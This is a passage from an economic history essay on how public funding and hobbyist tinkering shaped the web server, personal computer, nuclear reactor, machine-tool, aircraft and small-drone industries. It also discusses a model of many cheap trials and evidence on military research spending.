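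A web site also needs a server, the program that answers requests for pages. The Illinois centre had a popular free one, but its author, Rob McCool, left in 1994 and work on it stalled. People who ran web sites had been fixing faults and adding features for their own use. In early 1995 eight of them pooled their changes by e-mail and released the result as Apache. Within about a year it was the most widely used web server. Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb later counted nearly 400 people who had contributed code and some 3,000 who had reported faults. The 15 busiest contributors wrote more than 80 percent of the code.

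Apache was free, so it hardly showed up in economic statistics. In *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (2014), Greenstein and Frank Nagle sampled 1 percent of the public web servers in the United States and valued the copies of Apache as if their users had bought commercial software. They arrived at $2 billion to $12 billion, or 1.3 to 8.7 percent of the country's stock of packaged software. The range is wide because the value depends on what people would have bought instead. Some would have bought nothing, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out the value of the websites themselves.

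### The personal computer

The personal computer owed less to public programmes than e-mail or the web did. Its main component, the microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, came out of a commercial order. In 1969 the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel, a young Californian chip maker, for a set of special-purpose calculator chips. Ted Hoff, the engineer in charge, thought the design too complicated and suggested one general-purpose chip that software could adapt to each task. This became the first microprocessor, and it worked by 1971. The 8080, which followed in 1974, was powerful enough to run a small computer that one person could afford.

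Established computer makers experimented with these chips, but *Disintermediation* (Langlois 2021) shows that hobbyists built the industry. Ed Roberts ran a small electronics firm in Albuquerque that was deep in debt after Texas Instruments had driven down the price of calculators. He negotiated a bulk price of $75 for the 8080, which listed at $360, and designed the Altair, a kit based on the chip, to sell for under $400. The bank lent him $65,000 on the promise of a magazine cover story and sales of 400 kits. The story appeared in January 1975, and about 4,000 orders came in.

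The Altair was a box with lights and switches, and buyers had to find their own keyboard, screen and software. Roberts had promised many of these but could barely fill the orders for the box. However, he had built the machine with slots joined by 100 wires, the S-100 bus. Anyone who knew the layout of the wires could make a part to fit, and dozens of small firms and individuals did. One firm, IMSAI, copied the whole machine and sold about 13,000 between 1975 and 1978. It shipped them with CP/M, an operating system that the computer scientist Gary Kildall had written.

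Hobbyists formed clubs around the country to trade parts and information. As many as 750 people came to meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club, which usually met in an auditorium at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Lee Felsenstein, who ran the meetings and had been active in radical politics at Berkeley, wanted people to own computers "so that we could free ourselves from the constraints of institutions". He thought the community should design them together. Members passed around circuit diagrams and showed each other working machines.

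Steve Wozniak, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, designed the Apple I because he wanted a computer of his own. The 8080 cost too much, so he used a rival chip that he could get for $25. The club's members were not very impressed, but friends asked for the diagrams, and Steve Jobs concluded that they could sell the machine. The pair raised $1,300, partly by selling Jobs's van, and began assembling circuit boards in his parents' garage. They then took the idea to their employers, Hewlett-Packard and Atari. Despite their expertise in electronics, both companies passed up the personal computer, as the funding agencies had. Wozniak and Jobs formed Apple as a partnership in April 1976.

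Felsenstein believed that the S-100 design had already won. In a January 1977 club survey, 76 of members' 181 computers were Altairs or IMSAIs. But the hobbyists had been designing for people like themselves. That year Radio Shack, Commodore and Apple brought out complete machines that a buyer could take home and switch on, and none of them used the S-100 bus. Apple's revenue grew from about $750,000 in fiscal 1977 to $983 million in 1983.

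The Apple II kept the expansion slots of the hobbyists' machines. Jobs wanted a sealed product, but Wozniak insisted on eight slots, and outside firms soon made cards for them. Outsiders also found new uses for the machine. In 1979 Dan Bricklin, a business student tired of recalculating tables by hand, and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for a personal computer. It ran first on the Apple II and gave businesses a reason to buy a machine that Apple had aimed at the home.

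### A model of many cheap trials

A simple calculation explains why people without a plan can do better than a careful planner. Suppose that nobody can tell in advance which new use of a technology will be good. Each trial has a value that follows the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a mean of zero, meaning that the average idea is no better than what people already do. The standard deviation *s* measures how widely the values vary. People run *n* trials at a cost of *c* each and keep the best one:

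net gain = *s* × *k*(*n*) − *n* × *c*

Here *k*(*n*) is how far above the mean the best of *n* independent trials is expected to be, in standard deviations. The table gives every value as a multiple of *s*.

| Trials | Expected best | Net gain if a trial costs 0.01 *s* | Net gain if a trial costs 0.5 *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −3.5 |
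| 30 | 2.0 | 1.7 | −13.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −47.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | −6.8 | −496.8 |

As people try more things, their best result improves by less and less, while the total cost rises by the same amount with each trial. When a trial costs 0.01 *s*, the net gain peaks at about forty trials and is nearly as high at thirty. When a trial costs 0.5 *s*, no number of trials produces a net gain, even if people can discard a result that is worse than what they had before.

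A planner who picks a single use would need one better than about 98 percent of the possibilities to match the best of thirty trials. Some planners may manage that in a field they know well. Cheap trials have the greatest advantage in a new field, where *s* is large and foresight is poor, and much less in a mature technology, where everyone knows roughly what works and *s* is small.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, in *Design Rules* (2000), use the same mathematics to explain why modular products improve so fast. A modular design divides a product into parts that connect in fixed ways, so people can change one part without touching the others. Suppose a computer has four independent parts that contribute equally to its value. If the value of the whole machine has a standard deviation of *s*, the value of each part has a standard deviation of 0.5 *s*. The best of ten complete machines will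 be about 1.5 *s* above average. Combining the best of ten versions of each part gives a gain of 4 × 0.5 × 1.5, or about 3 *s*. If trying a part costs a quarter as much as trying a whole machine, the two approaches cost the same, but the second gives twice the gain.

Modular design also makes it easier to contribute. Someone with an idea for an Altair memory board had to make only the board. Because the internet separates the network from the programs that use it, Tomlinson's successors and Berners-Lee could likewise write new programs without changing the network. Baldwin and Clark add that somebody must first design the connections, which is costly, and that a poor choice will limit every later trial. Roberts chose his 100 wires in a hurry, and the hobbyists had to design their boards to fit them.

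The model leaves out at least three things, one of which is copying. Once somebody has found a good use, millions of others can copy it for almost nothing, so a successful trial can be worth far more to the public than to the person who made it. That person may even lose money. In February 1976 Bill Gates, whose new company had written a programming language for the Altair, complained in an open letter that fewer than one in ten Altair owners had paid for it. Tomlinson was on a salary, so he did not depend on such payments.

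The formula also leaves out the harm that failed trials can do to people other than those who make them. In 1971 Bob Thomas of BBN wrote Creeper, a program that spread copies of itself between TENEX computers, and Tomlinson had to write another, Reaper, to delete the copies. The first commercial junk mail went out on the ARPANET on 3 May 1978. If one trial in a thousand did damage worth 500 *s*, the expected harm would be 0.5 *s* per trial, and no trial would be worth making. Trial and error therefore suits mail programs but not reactors, unless someone limits the damage in advance.

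Trials are also not always independent, because people who read the same magazines and go to the same meetings try similar things. If the correlation between any two trials is one-half, the best of 100 is on average no better than the best of about 16 independent ones. The Homebrew members, for example, tried many variations on a computer for people who liked building computers. Firms that had started from a different idea of the customer won the mass market.

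### Public money behind the tinkerers

Many historians object that these people were tinkering with technology that governments had paid for. The Rosenzweig Center puts the federal share of American computer development funds at 75 to 80 percent in 1950, almost all of it military. Tomlinson worked for an ARPA contractor, on an ARPA network. Usenet's founders were graduate students using university computers. CERN belongs to a group of governments, and the NSF paid for the centre where Mosaic was developed.

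The hobbyists also had public help. The Stanford accelerator centre, where Homebrew met, was a federal research facility. Gates and his partners wrote much of their Altair software on a Harvard computer that the Defense Department had paid for. Langlois traces the local skills to amateur radio enthusiasts near San Francisco who started firms making vacuum tubes and other parts. Those firms thrived on defence contracts during the Second World War and the Korean War. Military buyers had also brought down the price of chips before hobbyists could afford them.

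The usual reply is that the funders had not chosen the uses. The best evidence for this is Kahn's remark, together with the auditors' complaint. ARPA's managers left open what people would do with the connection, but they chose the researchers, pressed reluctant universities to join and made TCP/IP compulsory on their network. Langlois (2015) therefore overstates the case in *The Internet as Collective Invention* when he writes, summarising a book by Greenstein, that the internet was not a product of industrial policy in any sense and that its emergence was "very much a spontaneous process".

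In the model, public money mostly lowered *c*, the cost of a trial, and tinkerers supplied the number and variety of trials. E-mail fits this division well. Tomlinson's program took him less than a day because ARPA had already paid for the lines, the switches and most of the computers on the network. He would almost certainly not have tried if he had needed to lease a telephone line and buy a second PDP-10 to find out whether anyone wanted network mail. The personal computer fits less neatly. A bank loan and the sale of a van paid for the decisive trials, and the public contribution had come a decade or more earlier, through chips and training that private customers might eventually have paid for themselves.

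## Technologies where money or tinkering was missing or came late

Computers, chips and the internet all had military funding and, eventually, plenty of tinkerers, so their history cannot show what happens when one is missing. Nuclear power had military money and almost no tinkering. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, developed around one military customer. Aircraft began with tinkerers, and the large military orders came later. Small drones came from hobbyists, and armies started buying them in bulk only after 2022.

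### Nuclear power and the Navy's reactor

Most reactors in use today descend from a submarine engine. In 1947 Hyman Rickover, a US Navy captain, wanted a nuclear submarine but had no formal requirement or budget for one, according to CSBA, a Washington defence think tank. He drafted a letter saying the Navy should pursue one by the mid-1950s, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, who headed the Navy, signed it that December. In 1950 the Navy decided to develop a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry heat away from the uranium. A prototype started up in Idaho in 1953.

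The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that controlled nuclear technology, then built the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant with a Pittsburgh utility at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The plant used the same type of reactor, which Ruttan calls a direct consequence of the Navy's decision. It began producing electricity in December 1957.

Outsiders had little chance to try anything else. Under a 1946 law, all information about nuclear energy was secret unless the government declassified it, nobody could patent a nuclear invention, and only the AEC could own the fuel. Congress loosened these rules in 1954 so that companies could get licences, data and patents. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) lists 22 experimental power reactor projects up to 1970, 18 of them wholly or partly owned by the AEC. It found that university researchers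 played no substantial role in developing commercial nuclear power.

The AEC's laboratories tried reactors with liquid fuel, and others that used sodium, oil-like organic liquids, helium or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen). From 1955 the AEC also helped utilities build demonstration plants, and by 1962 seven prototypes with different designs were running. But the alternatives to light water typically got one demonstration plant each.

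| Demonstration plant | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium coolant, graphite core | Differed from the small experiment that had worked; equipment failed, and the AEC dropped the design in 1964 |
| Piqua, Ohio | Organic liquid coolant | Started two years after its completion; the AEC dropped the design in 1963 |
| Fermi 1, Michigan | Sodium coolant, breeds its own fuel | Went ahead although the AEC's safety advisers wanted more research; the core partly melted in 1966 |
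| Yankee Rowe, Massachusetts | Light water | Worked, and companies sold larger versions |

By the mid-1960s the experiments had largely ended. Two light-water designs, one from Westinghouse and one from General Electric, had become the industry standard.

### Did the Navy lock in the wrong reactor?

Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that light water reactors won because of the Navy's head start, not because they were the best design for power stations. A technology becomes cheaper and less risky as people use it, so an early lead can grow until better rivals cannot catch up. Economists call this lock-in. Britain and France had built gas-cooled reactors and Canada had chosen heavy water, but the United States promoted light water in Europe, and France switched to it from its own design in 1969.

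An invented example shows how lock-in works. Suppose each design gets 20 percent cheaper with every doubling of the number built. The first light-water plant costs 100, and the first plant of a better design costs 90. If the Navy and the AEC have already paid for eight light-water plants, the eighth costs about 51. A utility choosing between 51 and 90 will buy light water, and so will the next one. If light water stayed at 51, the better design would catch up at about its sixth plant, after its buyers had paid about 80 more in total than they would have for light water. No single utility has a reason to pay that, although all of them would gain later.

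Gillespie and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that light water proved the most economical and reliable design in the AEC's own experiments and demonstrations. The Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a light-water one after less than two years. These results do not refute Cowan, since light water had years more development behind it than its rivals. But they make it hard to say that the government ignored a better reactor that was ready to build.

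A bigger difficulty for Cowan's argument is that American reactors did not get cheaper with experience, and utilities were acting on expected savings. In 1963 General Electric began selling complete plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse followed. The two companies lost heavily on about 14 of these plants and stopped offering fixed prices in 1966. Utilities took the low prices as a sign that the technology was mature and ordered 44 more plants without a fixed price in the next year and a half.

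The first full-scale commercial nuclear plants opened only at the end of the 1960s. By then utilities had ordered another 70 gigawatts, roughly 70 large reactors, without knowing what a finished plant would cost to build or run. Builders also had little chance to learn from one job to the next, since 31 of the 61 utilities that bought reactors bought only one.

### Why reactor costs rose

For US nuclear plants begun in 1974 and 1975, the average cost after inflation was 440 percent higher than for those begun in 1966 and 1967. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) fitted a learning curve to 107 US plants and found a learning rate of minus 115 percent, meaning that costs rose 115 percent with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. They also found that costs rose for all four of the most frequently built standard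 designs, and that for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

This rate measures what happened as capacity grew, but much else changed in those years. The usual explanations are safety regulation, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and larger plants.

The accident clearly mattered. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* finds that reactors still under construction when it happened had a median cost 2.8 times as high as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. But costs had been climbing for more than a decade. According to ANS's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, a 1968 government report estimated that they had risen 15 to 20 percent in a year, with general inflation in wages and materials accounting for only about 6 points. The accident also did not slow every plant that opened after it, since St. Lucie 2 in Florida opened four years later and took only six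 years to build.

Larger plants were supposed to be cheaper per kilowatt. The US Energy Information Administration tested this in 1986, and Gillespie and colleagues reproduce its estimates. In simplified form, they are:

cost per kilowatt ∝ size^(−0.569) × construction time^(1.21)

construction time ∝ size^(0.732)

If construction time stayed the same, doubling a plant's size would cut the cost per kilowatt by about a third. But doubling the size also made construction about 66 percent longer, which alone raised the cost by 85 percent. Together, the two effects made the larger plant about 25 percent more expensive per kilowatt (0.674 × 1.85 ≈ 1.25). The estimated damage from delays is probably too low because the study left out at least 26 unfinished plants, including some of the slowest.

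The effect of regulation is harder to separate from other causes of rising costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A government database listed new safety rules as a cause of these, but also rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale. Safety rules also explain only part of the increase in the cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. On recent projects, labour productivity was as low as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

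These causes reinforced one another. Larger plants took longer to build, and a plant that takes twelve years instead of four is more likely to face new rules during construction. Redesigning a half-built plant costs far more than applying a new rule to the next one.

Other countries did better. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of research by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in seven countries and concludes that rising costs are not inherent to the technology. Costs fell steadily in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the plants. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, but halved in China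 by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. It attributes the Chinese result to Chinese-made parts, stable rules and cheap state finance.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering's team of selecting its data and object to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. At an 8 percent rate, with spending spread evenly, interest adds about 22 percent to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build and 58 percent for one that takes twelve. Liu and colleagues also use overnight costs. They later noted that their figure had shown the low estimate of $4 per watt for recent French construction, while French auditors put it above $10 in 2025. Eash-Gates and colleagues add that few independently checked figures exist for China, Japan or South Korea. The American cost increase is clear,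 but the size of the Asian savings is less certain.

South Korea and China had no reactor hobbyists either. They imported designs that others had already tested and kept building similar plants with the same organisations, so tinkering was not needed to make reactors cheaper. Its absence mattered more for the choice of designs, because a utility or university that believed in the sodium or organic reactor could not keep developing it after the AEC gave up.

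Reactor experiments have recently resumed. A presidential order told the US Department of Energy to authorise three new test reactors, with the goal of starting a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Deployable Energy's Unity reactor had met the goal, and soon reported a fourth success, by Aalo Atomics. World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) reports that the second reactor to succeed, from the start-up Valar Atomics, had travelled to Utah on a military aircraft.

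Valar's and Aalo's tests ran at zero power (the chain reaction sustained itself without producing useful heat), so they provide little evidence about the cost of electricity. The rule described in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026) may be a more lasting change. Since October 2026, companies applying for a commercial licence can use test data from reactors that the energy and defence departments authorised. More firms can now experiment, but each still needs government permission.

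### Machine tools built for the Air Force

On an ordinary milling machine, a machinist turns handwheels to move the metal past the cutter. In the late 1940s John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, used punched-card equipment to calculate points along a curve, and his machinists cut to each point. The Air Force needed parts with complicated curves for its new jets, and in 1949 it gave Parsons a research contract to automate the method. He brought in MIT's Servomechanisms Laboratory, which wanted a more ambitious machine that steered the cutter continuously in three directions at once. MIT soon dealt directly with the Air Force and demonstrated the machine in 1952.

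Hardly any company wanted to buy a numerically controlled machine tool, so in the mid-1950s the Air Force paid for more than 100 and put them in its contractors' factories. It also backed Automatically Programmed Tools (APT), a programming language that needed a large computer and specialist programmers.

In *Forces of Production* (1984), David Noble estimated that the military spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. He argued that the Air Force asked for performance with little regard to cost, so the industry developed machines that only large aircraft contractors could afford or program. By 1978 only about 2 percent of American machine tools were numerically controlled.

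Noble thought a cheaper method, record-playback, had been available. A skilled machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then replayed the tape to make copies. A small shop could have done this without a programmer. General Electric developed such a system in the 1940s, but the industry did little with it. Noble blamed the Air Force, as well as managers and engineers who wanted to take control of the work away from machinists.

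The cheaper machines eventually came from Japan. Fanuc, which began as part of the electronics firm Fujitsu, made standard controls for many machine builders and switched to microprocessors in the 1970s. Japanese firms concentrated on simple lathes and machining centres that small workshops could afford. By the early 1980s they supplied about half of the numerically controlled lathes and machining centres sold in the United States, and in 1986 the US government negotiated limits on their exports.

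Noble's critics answer that the technology developed as it did for good reasons. Record-playback could copy only what a machinist could cut by hand, including any mistakes, and machinists could not cut many jet parts by hand. Simpler American machines, which moved the tool from point to point for drilling, were on sale from the 1950s. The Japanese firms also benefited from the Air Force's money, since Fujitsu's engineers started from research that MIT had published.

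The decline of American toolmakers also has other explanations. In *When the Machine Stopped* (1989), Max Holland followed one Californian firm, Burgmaster, and put much of the blame on the conglomerate that bought it and the debt from a later buyout.

Timing is the strongest evidence against Noble's main claim. If Air Force requirements had been the main obstacle for small shops, workshops in countries without such a customer should have automated much earlier. Japanese workshops bought few numerically controlled machine tools until the mid-1970s, when microprocessors made the controls cheap. A cheap machine was probably impossible in 1955, whatever the Air Force wanted. Noble is more convincing about the years after the mid-1970s. American firms had spent two decades serving a customer who didn't mind the price, and most of them were slow to design for anyone else.

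VHSIC, the Defense Department's chip programme of the 1980s, had a similar problem with specifications, but by then the commercial chip industry was large enough to ignore them.

### Aircraft

People were experimenting with flight long before any army bought an aeroplane. The English landowner George Cayley worked out in 1799 that a fixed wing could provide lift while a separate device pushed the machine forward. Later inventors hardly knew of his work, and according to John Anderson's textbook *Introduction to Flight*, there were no major advances in the next fifty years.

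Octave Chanute, a French-born railway engineer in Chicago, collected earlier attempts at flight, including the failures, in his book *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). He corresponded with experimenters in several countries, passed their results on, and tested gliders with some of them on the shore of Lake Michigan. The Wright brothers read the book, wrote to him in 1900 and stayed in touch until he died in 1910. This was collective invention, like the sharing among Cleveland's iron makers, but almost nobody in Chanute's circle was selling anything yet.

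The US government did fund one early attempt. In 1898 the War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a flying machine that could carry a person. His smaller unmanned models had flown well, but the full-size machine crashed on both its launches in 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights spent about $1,000 of their own money. They tested many small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides in 1902 before adding an engine, while Langley had only two chances to find out what was wrong with his full-size machine. A comparison of two teams is weak evidence about military funding, but it does show the value of being able to fail many times at low cost.

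The sharing ended once the Wrights had something to sell, much as it does in Meyer's account of collective invention. They received a broad patent in 1906 on their method of keeping an aeroplane level and sued their competitors, including Glenn Curtiss. Chanute thought they were claiming too much, and his friendship with them soured. The lawsuits went on until 1917, when the government pressed manufacturers to pool their patents.

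Many histories blame the patents for America falling behind Europe. The legal scholars Ron Katznelson and John Howells disputed this in 2015, arguing there is little evidence that the patents stopped anyone from building aircraft. Ruttan instead attributes Europe's lead to its governments buying aircraft to prepare for war.

The US Army ordered its first aeroplane from the Wrights in 1908, but American military orders stayed small until the First World War. US factories made 14,020 aircraft in 1918, all but 29 of them military, and only 328 in 1920. Ruttan thinks orders from the Army and the Post Office, which had begun to carry mail by air, saved the industry from complete collapse.

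The government also paid for research that any manufacturer could use. Congress set up the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA) in 1915, although a Navy official objected that it would duplicate the Navy's work. Its best-known early result was a streamlined cover that reduced the drag of an aircraft engine by 60 percent. The engineers found the shape by repeated testing, before anyone had a theory of why it worked. Most of NACA's research before the Second World War was useful for both civil and military aircraft.

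Such research could also come from outside NACA. The Guggenheim fund, a private charity, paid for aeronautics at seven universities, and manufacturers in California preferred the laboratory the fund supported at the California Institute of Technology. That laboratory became so popular that it asked the government for money to keep up with demand.

The established organisations also missed the jet engine. NACA rejected the idea in 1923 because a jet would burn too much fuel and need too much maintenance. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany began work with their own resources, and von Ohain tested a prototype he had built in a garage. Britain's Air Ministry hesitated to support Whittle because the money would come out of piston-engine research. Military money paid for much of the later development, and the United States had to bring in Whittle and other British engineers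 to help it catch up.

The Boeing 707 drew on the company's work on the B-47 jet bomber and on the Air Force's tanker order. Boeing still took some of the risk itself, spending about $16 million of its own money on a prototype that flew in July 1954. The Air Force ordered its first tankers within weeks of that flight. Boeing later widened the airliner's body to suit the airlines.

Ruttan thinks that without the armed forces, commercial aircraft would have developed more slowly between the wars, and the 707 and 747 would have come substantially later. The economist Jurgen Brauer disagrees in *Review article* (2007), pointing out that civilians were ahead of the military at the start. A German company was running passenger airships before the First World War, and by 1914 Zeppelin's airships had carried some 40,000 people. Brauer suggests that military money may have diverted aviation for 80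 years towards designs that suited air forces but held back civil flying.

The diversion theory is weak. Early airships used flammable hydrogen, and airlines of the 1930s chose aeroplanes such as the Douglas DC-3 because they could make money with them. Brauer makes a stronger point when he says that Ruttan never asks what would have happened without military funding. Britain's de Havilland Comet jet carried passengers in 1952, six years before the Boeing 707 entered service, although airlines had to stop flying it in 1954 after two broke up in the air. Jet airliners were coming anyway, and the Air Force's money probably brought a good American one forward by some years, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

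### Small drones

Small drones needed parts that hobbyists could not have made. The Defense Department had paid for GPS, and DARPA had helped fund the tiny motion sensors that phone makers later bought by the million. By the late 2000s anyone could buy these parts for a few dollars each.

In 2007 Chris Anderson, the editor of the magazine *Wired*, started a website called DIY Drones for people who wanted to build their own drones. One member, Jordi Muñoz, a young Mexican living in California, made an autopilot from a cheap hobby circuit board, and he and Anderson founded the company 3D Robotics. Their work grew into ArduPilot, free software that keeps an aircraft level and flies it along a planned route. Hundreds of volunteers have since added to it. Students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich began a similar project, PX4, and people who raced small drones wrote their own flight software.

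In the United States, hobbyists could fly small drones without a licence, while businesses generally needed special permission until 2016. As with personal computers, a firm with a finished product then won most of the customers. DJI, a Chinese company that Frank Wang founded in 2006 as a student in Hong Kong, sold drones that worked out of the box, and 3D Robotics had stopped making its own by 2016.

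Ukrainian volunteers, among them model aircraft builders and computer specialists, began adapting civilian drones for their army in 2014. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, volunteers bought thousands of DJI drones for scouting, and small workshops turned racing drones into weapons. The government then started a programme to buy drones for the military in July 2022, and in 2023 it raised drone makers' maximum profit on state contracts to 25 percent. According to Ukrainian officials, Ukraine had seven drone makers before the invasion and about 500 by 2025.

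Reuters reported in March 2025 that the Defence Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted drones that year, three times as many as in 2024. By early 2026 officials were talking about more than 7 million drones a year. These are plans and claims by a government at war, so the true output is uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that such drones caused 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses. They also found that 60 to 80 percent of the drones never reached their targets. Each drone costs about $500, so an army can accept that failure rate.

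Ukraine has also made it easier for users to influence designs. Workshops near the front modify drones and tell manufacturers what went wrong, sometimes within days. Since 2025, units have earned points for strikes confirmed on video and can spend the points on equipment in an online government shop. Soldiers therefore help decide which manufacturers get orders.

Ukraine also used the hobbyists' software ArduPilot in its June 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, 404 Media reported. Anderson said the project had started in his basement. ArduPilot's developers have a code of conduct against knowingly helping to make weapons, but the software is free, so they can't control who uses it. Another drawback of relying on hobby parts is that most come from China, which has restricted some exports.

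The United States is now trying to use large orders to move small attack drones down the learning curve. In December 2025 the Defense Department published a plan to order 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each, then increase the orders in stages to 150,000 at about $2,300 each. In February 2026 it began the first competition, in which soldiers flew the companies' drones. If total orders pass 300,000, as planned, cumulative output will grow about tenfold. Reaching the target price would then require the price to fall about 21 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, which is at the low end of the range Tilton found for early semiconductors.

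### Cost, permission and timing

The cases differ most in what it cost to try something and who was allowed to.

| Technology | Rough cost of one early trial | Who could make it | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Tens of millions of dollars | The AEC and its licensees | Military money |
| Machine tools | Several hundred thousand dollars | Air Force contractors, later any toolmaker | Military money |
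| Aircraft | About $1,000 for the Wrights | Anyone | Tinkering |
| Small drones | A few hundred dollars | Anyone, within flying rules | Tinkering, with parts that military research had helped create |

The model of many cheap trials, which works best when each trial is cheap and the results could vary widely, explains part of the pattern. Drones fit it well, since a trial was cheap and nobody knew what people would use them for. Reactors fit it badly, because a trial was very expensive and even the best possible reactor would have produced the same electricity as a coal plant, which limited the possible gain. The AEC was therefore right to try only a few reactor designs. Its mistake, and the utilities', was to let the industry order dozens of large plants before the results of those trials were known.

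Permission matters separately from cost. Even a university with enough money could not have built a reactor in 1950, whereas civilians could build satellite navigation receivers long before the government gave them the accurate signal. But restrictions and high costs often go together, and danger can cause both. A failed drone usually harms only its owner, while a failed reactor can harm a region. Removing the licences would not have made reactors as easy to experiment with as drones.

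When military money came early, it tended to settle the design. The Navy's need for a reactor that would fit in a submarine and the Air Force's need for a machine that could cut jet parts shaped what civilians could buy later. Armies that bought aircraft and drones, by contrast, could choose from many existing designs. Military money also came first for computers, but von Neumann's report and the Army's openness let other people change the design. Reactor builders did not have that freedom until 1954, when the Navy's prototype was already running.

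## What the statistics say about military research spending

Nobody can say how many years sooner the jet airliner arrived because of Air Force money, and the same is true of chips, computers and networks. Judging how much military funding contributed requires knowing what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Ruttan relied on his own judgement. Several teams of economists have since looked for cases in which research money rose or fell for reasons unrelated to a technology's prospects, and compared the results across industries, counties and firms.

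### Ruttan's counterfactual and its critics

Ruttan concludes that commercial development in each industry he studied would have been "substantially delayed" without military research and procurement. Brauer quotes him as writing that nuclear power would not have appeared at all, and that the kind of computing Licklider imagined would have taken perhaps "at least another decade".

The value of military funding for a technology depends heavily on how long the technology would have been delayed without it. In a hypothetical case, a technology brings benefits of $100 billion a year forever, which are worth $2 trillion today at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. If military funding brought the technology forward by ten years, it accounts for about $770 billion of that value, or 39 percent. If it brought the technology forward by one year, it accounts for about $95 billion, or 5 percent. Either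 estimate should also subtract the value of whatever the same money and engineers would have produced elsewhere.

In *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, a 2006 review of Ruttan's book, Robert Higgs makes three objections to Ruttan's method. One is that Ruttan apparently chose his six industries because he already knew the government had been important in them. Ruttan's own account supports this. He writes that he noticed the military's part in many of these technologies only after finishing an earlier book, and then wrote the new one about it.

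Higgs also argues that no number of careful case histories can answer the main question of what the spending returned overall, after costs. Weapons have no market price, so an economist could at best calculate the commercial part of the return. His last objection is the opportunity cost, or what people gave up when scientists and money went to military projects. Ruttan concedes much of this, calling the military technologies "inordinately expensive" and saying that in most cases nobody calculated whether they were worth the cost even as weapons.

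Higgs has no counterfactual of his own, however. He expects inventors in free markets never to run out of promising ideas, but he doesn't show that they would have developed these particular technologies as soon.

Brauer looks for evidence that civilians were already developing the technologies credited to the military. Dutch shipyards kept stores of interchangeable parts in the 1600s, long before the US Army ordered guns made with them, and John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry in the United States and Konrad Zuse in Germany had digital computers working in 1941. His best example is the first American satellite. An Army team launched it on 31 January 1958 with a rocket based on missile technology. On 17 March a second team reached orbit with Vanguard, a rocket developed from ones built for weather research. Without the missile, the United States would have waited about six weeks longer. But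 the Naval Research Laboratory ran Vanguard, so the example doesn't show that the country could have reached orbit without military money.

Brauer also asks why the government could not have given network research to the NSF in the late 1950s instead of waiting until the 1980s. The work of Davies in Britain and Pouzin in France shows that packet switching did not need a defence ministry, but both ran short of civilian money. The NSF could have replaced ARPA only if Congress had given it comparable sums and its officials had spent them as freely. Higgs makes nearly the same point when he writes that the military label matters mainly for political reasons, because Congress has funded war-related research most generously.

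### Does public research money displace private money?

One measurable part of the opportunity cost is crowding out, in which firms spend less of their own money on research because the government pays for more of it in their industry. This would happen if the country had a fixed number of radar engineers and the military hired them away. But firms may also spend more, which is called crowding in. A laboratory that a firm built for a military contract can make a civilian project cheap enough to attempt, a contract can help a firm that banks won't lend to, and rivals may learn from the research.

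A simple comparison of public and private spending can't show whether public money increases or reduces private research, because governments don't hand out money at random. If they support struggling industries, public money will seem to reduce private research, and if they back thriving ones, it will seem to increase it.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, got around this with an instrumental variable, a quantity that affects public research funding but has no other connection with what firms decide to spend. They used predicted defence research funding, which they calculated by multiplying each government's total defence research budget by the share that a given industry would be expected to receive. To keep a country's own industrial policy out of the calculation, they took the shares from the United States and France in the year before,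 giving more weight to whichever had patents more like the country's own.

Defence budgets change for political reasons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US defence research spending rose from 0.45 percent of national income that year to 0.59 percent in 2008, while Germany kept cutting its forces. Japan increased its spending after North Korea tested missiles in the late 1990s. Aerospace firms received much of these increases and textile firms almost none, although neither industry had caused them.

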